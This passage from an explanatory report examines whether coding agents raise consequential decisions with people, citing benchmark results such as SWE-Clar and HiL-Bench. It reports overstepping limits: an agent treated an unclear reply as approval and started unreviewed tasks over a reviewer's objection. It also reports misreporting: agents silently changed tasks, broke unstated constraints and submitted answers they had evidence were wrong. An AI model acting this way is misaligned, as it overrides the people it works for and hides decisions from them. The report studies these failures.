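In one case, the developer had asked for unanswered chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design set the limit at five minutes. Nothing in the document looked wrong. The 0.2% is low by design, because Farrag excluded any contradictions that a reviewer could spot without the conversation. A team that uses a second agent should therefore give it the conversation, or a record of the decisions, as well as the plan.

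Developers also have to read the agent's report, and those who skim plans may skim the report too. A single review listed 23 findings on average, and about 18 of them matched none of the planted defects, though some of those may have been real problems. Pooling three reviews caught more of the planted defects but produced about 69 findings, including any duplicates.

Better reviewing agents would still need a person, because an agent can check a plan only against choices somebody has made. If the developer said that customers with single sign-on must not get a reset link, the agent can catch a plan that sends them one. If nobody has considered the matter, the agent can at best raise it, because its own preference would be another unreviewed decision. Agarwal and colleagues similarly object to leaving spec review to agents, which they say removes the one point where a person decides what the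 software should do.

In one of Abdo and Brom's own projects, a correct warning didn't reach the person who should have decided. While revising a book, the main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an unclear reply as consent to replace them and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks and that one of them left a decision to the agent carrying it out. The main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking the authors, who later objected and had the change reversed.

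## Whether agents know which decisions need a person

Short plans and questions during the work are safe only if the agent notices when a consequential decision is open and raises it with a person. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. OpenAI illustrates this claim with examples, but results from independent tests are more mixed.

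### What agents learn when told to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents question a client before building software. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website, that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra identified the important requirements from the original conversations between client and freelancer, and two reviewers checked the resulting tasks. The agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace with some files and data. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the model playing the client, has the full requirements.

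The client answers truthfully but volunteers little. It gives the rules for any one part of the specification the agent asks about, but if the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. A supervisor, also GPT-5.6 Luna, checks each reply before the agent sees it and returns any that are wrong, leave out something the agent asked for, or reveal too much. The supervisor asked for changes on 561 of 4,418 questions. The changes corrected a wrong reply in 46.0% of those cases and spoiled a correct one in 2.9%.

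The agent can ask as many questions as it likes and decides when to stop. It then builds the software without further help and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In a separate session that starts from the same conversation, the agent also answers questions about what the client wants. There are 512 of these questions, one for each requirement.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about requirements | Withheld requirements learned in full |
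|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 249 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 261 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 212 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 220 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 202 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 201 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 172 |

Excluding unusually short and long conversations, the models learned an average of 33.6% to 53.7% of the withheld requirements in full. Even the most thorough model stopped asking while still missing all or part of nearly half of the withheld ones. The agents worked out some of the rest from the files or partial answers, which helps explain why they scored much higher on the questions about requirements.

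Asking still made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks when it couldn't talk to the client, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. If someone already knows the requirements, writing them down is better than waiting for the agent to ask.

When Li and colleagues also let these two models ask questions while coding, the pass rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers suspect the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. This is evidence against having agents ask as decisions come up, although these were the two weakest models in the test and they were building new software. In an existing application, an agent may find a gap such as the calendar link only by working on the code.

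The study mostly measures how well agents ask questions when told to. Li and colleagues instructed the agents to look for missing decisions and to check that they understood the inputs, outputs and acceptance conditions. An agent working from an approved plan has less reason to suspect that something is missing.

### How often agents ask on their own

Older models rarely asked questions unless told to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 descriptions of software problems so that important details were missing. The models normally started work without asking. When encouraged to ask, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could reliably tell the shortened descriptions from the complete ones, with accuracies of 84% and 89%.

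*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are necessary facts that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory and that the agent can't look up or reasonably guess. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies a fact if the question is about a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

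Agents usually had to start work to find the blockers. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. So although the models in SWE-Clar did better when they asked all their questions first, an agent that can't explore before asking will miss many important questions.

The table shows the results for the coding tasks in spring 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

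| Model | Blockers it asked about | Questions that concerned a blocker | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Each of these models asked about fewer than 40% of the blockers, and between 43% and 74% of their questions were unnecessary. The success rates are low because the test is designed so that an agent must resolve every blocker in a task to solve it.

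Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the standings on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 has 59.0%, and GPT-5.3-Codex has 4.3%. These figures appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved within three attempts, so they don't measure how many needless questions the models asked.

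Models are still better at solving complete tasks than at finding what is missing from incomplete ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0% on HiL-Bench, but Scale Labs lists it at 99.4% on a set of fully specified coding tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and tools differ. HiL-Bench probably also overstates how well models find missing information, because their instructions mention the colleague and tell them to ask about anything they can't resolve. A developer also usually wants the first attempt to be right.

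What a request leaves out affects how often agents ask questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent tools on 48 tasks, each with a complete request and several incomplete ones. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the test measured only whether they asked.

| Subject of the gap | Agent asked when it was missing | Agent asked when it was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
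| Goal | 31.8% | 13.2% |
| Inputs and background | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 4.9% | 5.8% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal can't finish, so it has an obvious reason to ask, but it can finish without knowing the constraints. When the request left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about as many as with the full request, and every completed run broke an omitted constraint. The experiment's design partly explains this, since an agent may get no hint that a rule exists. In one task with an ambiguous constraint, for example, the tool descriptions presented secret material as useful for validation. But an agent adding password resets may also get no hint if nobody mentions what the company promised employers about single sign-on.

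There is less evidence on how the newest models behave in ordinary use. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, some of whom leave out requirements. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% about something the user had already said, and the rest about no requirement. These weren't coding tasks, so the rates for software could be quite different.

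Developers can easily make an agent ask more questions, but more of them will be needless. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-science agents whose prompt encouraged them to ask questions did so often on ambiguous tasks, but also on fully specified ones. A prompt that discouraged questions cut the needless ones, but the agents then often chose an interpretation of an ambiguous task without telling anyone.

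### Three ways an agent can fail to raise a decision

Sometimes the agent doesn't notice that it has made a choice. In one HiL-Bench task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges in a database. It dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind, without recognising that it had changed the task. Having a colleague to ask helped the GPT models tested by Trinh et al. little, because the models seldom detected a gap.

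In other cases the agent notices the problem and carries on anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which the model had pursued the wrong objective or made something up, and in nine of them it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong. When it could ask a colleague, it still had such evidence in eight of 20. An agent working on the password reset would be doing the same if it wrote "unclear whether single sign-on accounts need passwords, assume yes" in its reasoning and never told the developer.

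The tool an agent runs in may affect how often it asks questions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran the same small OpenAI model in two tools. The model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated way to do it.

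An agent can also ask about trivia while deciding something important without asking. Most of the needless questions in *Ambig-DS* were about style, repeated information the agent already had, or asked for guidance outside the task. Suppose the agent adding password resets asks whether the email should greet customers by their first name, but lets customers with single sign-on set a password without telling the developer. This could be worse than asking nothing, because a developer who has just answered several questions may assume the agent has raised everything important.

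### When a question is worth the interruption

A sensible agent would ask a person when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from interrupting them. If *p* is the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the loss from an interruption, it should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*. The chance of error must therefore be above *c* ÷ *L* to justify a question.

Suppose a question takes the developer 10 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to two decisions about the password reset.

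| Decision | Chance of guessing wrong | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Lowest chance that justifies asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May single sign-on accounts reset a password? | 40% | 2,400 minutes | 960 minutes | 0.4% | Yes |
| New table or new columns for tokens? | 50% | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% | No |

The agent is less sure about the table, but it should ask about single sign-on. A wrong guess there would take about 40 hours to fix. Even if the agent were 99% sure of its guess, the expected rework would be 24 minutes, more than twice the time needed to ask. An agent that asks only when it feels unsure would wrongly ask about the table and guess about single sign-on.

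By the same calculation, an agent shouldn't ask about every gap. For a requirement that most models infer, like those that TestJack counts against a solution, *p* is small, so a question is worthwhile only if a mistake would be serious.

The rule assumes that the person knows the answer. If the person would be wrong with probability *r*, asking saves only (*p* − *r*) × *L*. A developer who has never seen the contracts with employers may do no better than the agent on single sign-on, so the agent should suggest asking whoever handles those contracts. *Asking What Matters* (2026) shows that a small model can learn to ask questions that are relevant to the task and the user can answer. The model did as well as GPT-5 on incomplete coding tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

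How disruptive an interruption is also changes during a task. It is less disruptive if the agent can put several questions in one message or keep working while it waits, and it may be more disruptive after a long series of questions.

### Why the agent's estimates are the weak point

A developer can make a reasonable guess at how disruptive an interruption would be. The agent has to estimate the other two quantities, and it often gets them wrong.

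Suppose the agent estimates only a 5% chance that it is wrong about single sign-on, because most applications it has seen let every user reset a password. It also estimates that a mistake would take 60 minutes to fix, because it counts the time to change the code but not the time to deal with employers. The expected loss is then 3 minutes, so it doesn't ask. With these numbers, getting either estimate right would be enough to make it ask. A 40% chance of losing 60 minutes comes to 24 minutes, and a 5% chance of losing 2,400 minutes comes to 120. But if the agent never notices the decision, it makes neither estimate.

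Agents tend to underestimate the chance of a mistake when a standard solution exists. Trinh and colleagues think this is why most models they tested found fewer blockers in coding tasks than in database tasks. In coding tasks, the models fill gaps with familiar patterns from ordinary software engineering, while an undefined business term in a database looks more like something to ask about. Richter and Papadakis found that a model often misreads a vague request the same way each time, so an agent can't fully check its confidence by solving the task several times.

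Running code gives the agent better evidence for choosing what to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that collects many possible questions, then uses the meaning of the request and the behaviour of running programs to decide which are worth asking. With the same limit of five questions, it chose better ones than methods that left the choice to the model. The method helps with choices that change what a program does, but the agent can't learn from it that one change would break a promise to an employer while another would only annoy a tester.

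Agents also seem to pay little attention to how much harm a mistake could do. Ji and colleagues gave them 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a repository or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways. Some wordings left it unclear which object the user meant, and some placed the work on a shared or live system where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo.

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it wasn't. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, asked a question in 42.0% of safer runs and 47.1% of riskier ones. Agents asked more when the object was unclear, probably because they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. A warning that the system is live doesn't suggest a particular question. The risk appeared only in the wording of the request, and all the models in this study were small or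 are now old, so newer models may be more careful.

Training could improve both estimates, but current methods mostly teach agents to find gaps. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on HiL-Bench tasks, and it got better at asking and at solving tasks. Practice on database tasks also helped it with coding. The model earned 0.3 points for a question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for any other question. Counting only those points, asking raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being about a blocker (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75). The model also earned points at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Both rewards count every blocker equally, so they don't teach the model which wrong guesses would do the most harm.

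Until agents can better judge how serious a mistake would be, the developer can make some of those judgments for them. The plan for the password reset could say, "Ask before deciding anything that affects who can get into an account or what we have promised customers." The agent then only has to work out whether a decision belongs to one of those groups. For single sign-on, that should be enough if the agent finds the code that handles it. The calendar link is harder, because the agent has to realise that a link for viewing bookings is also a way into an account.
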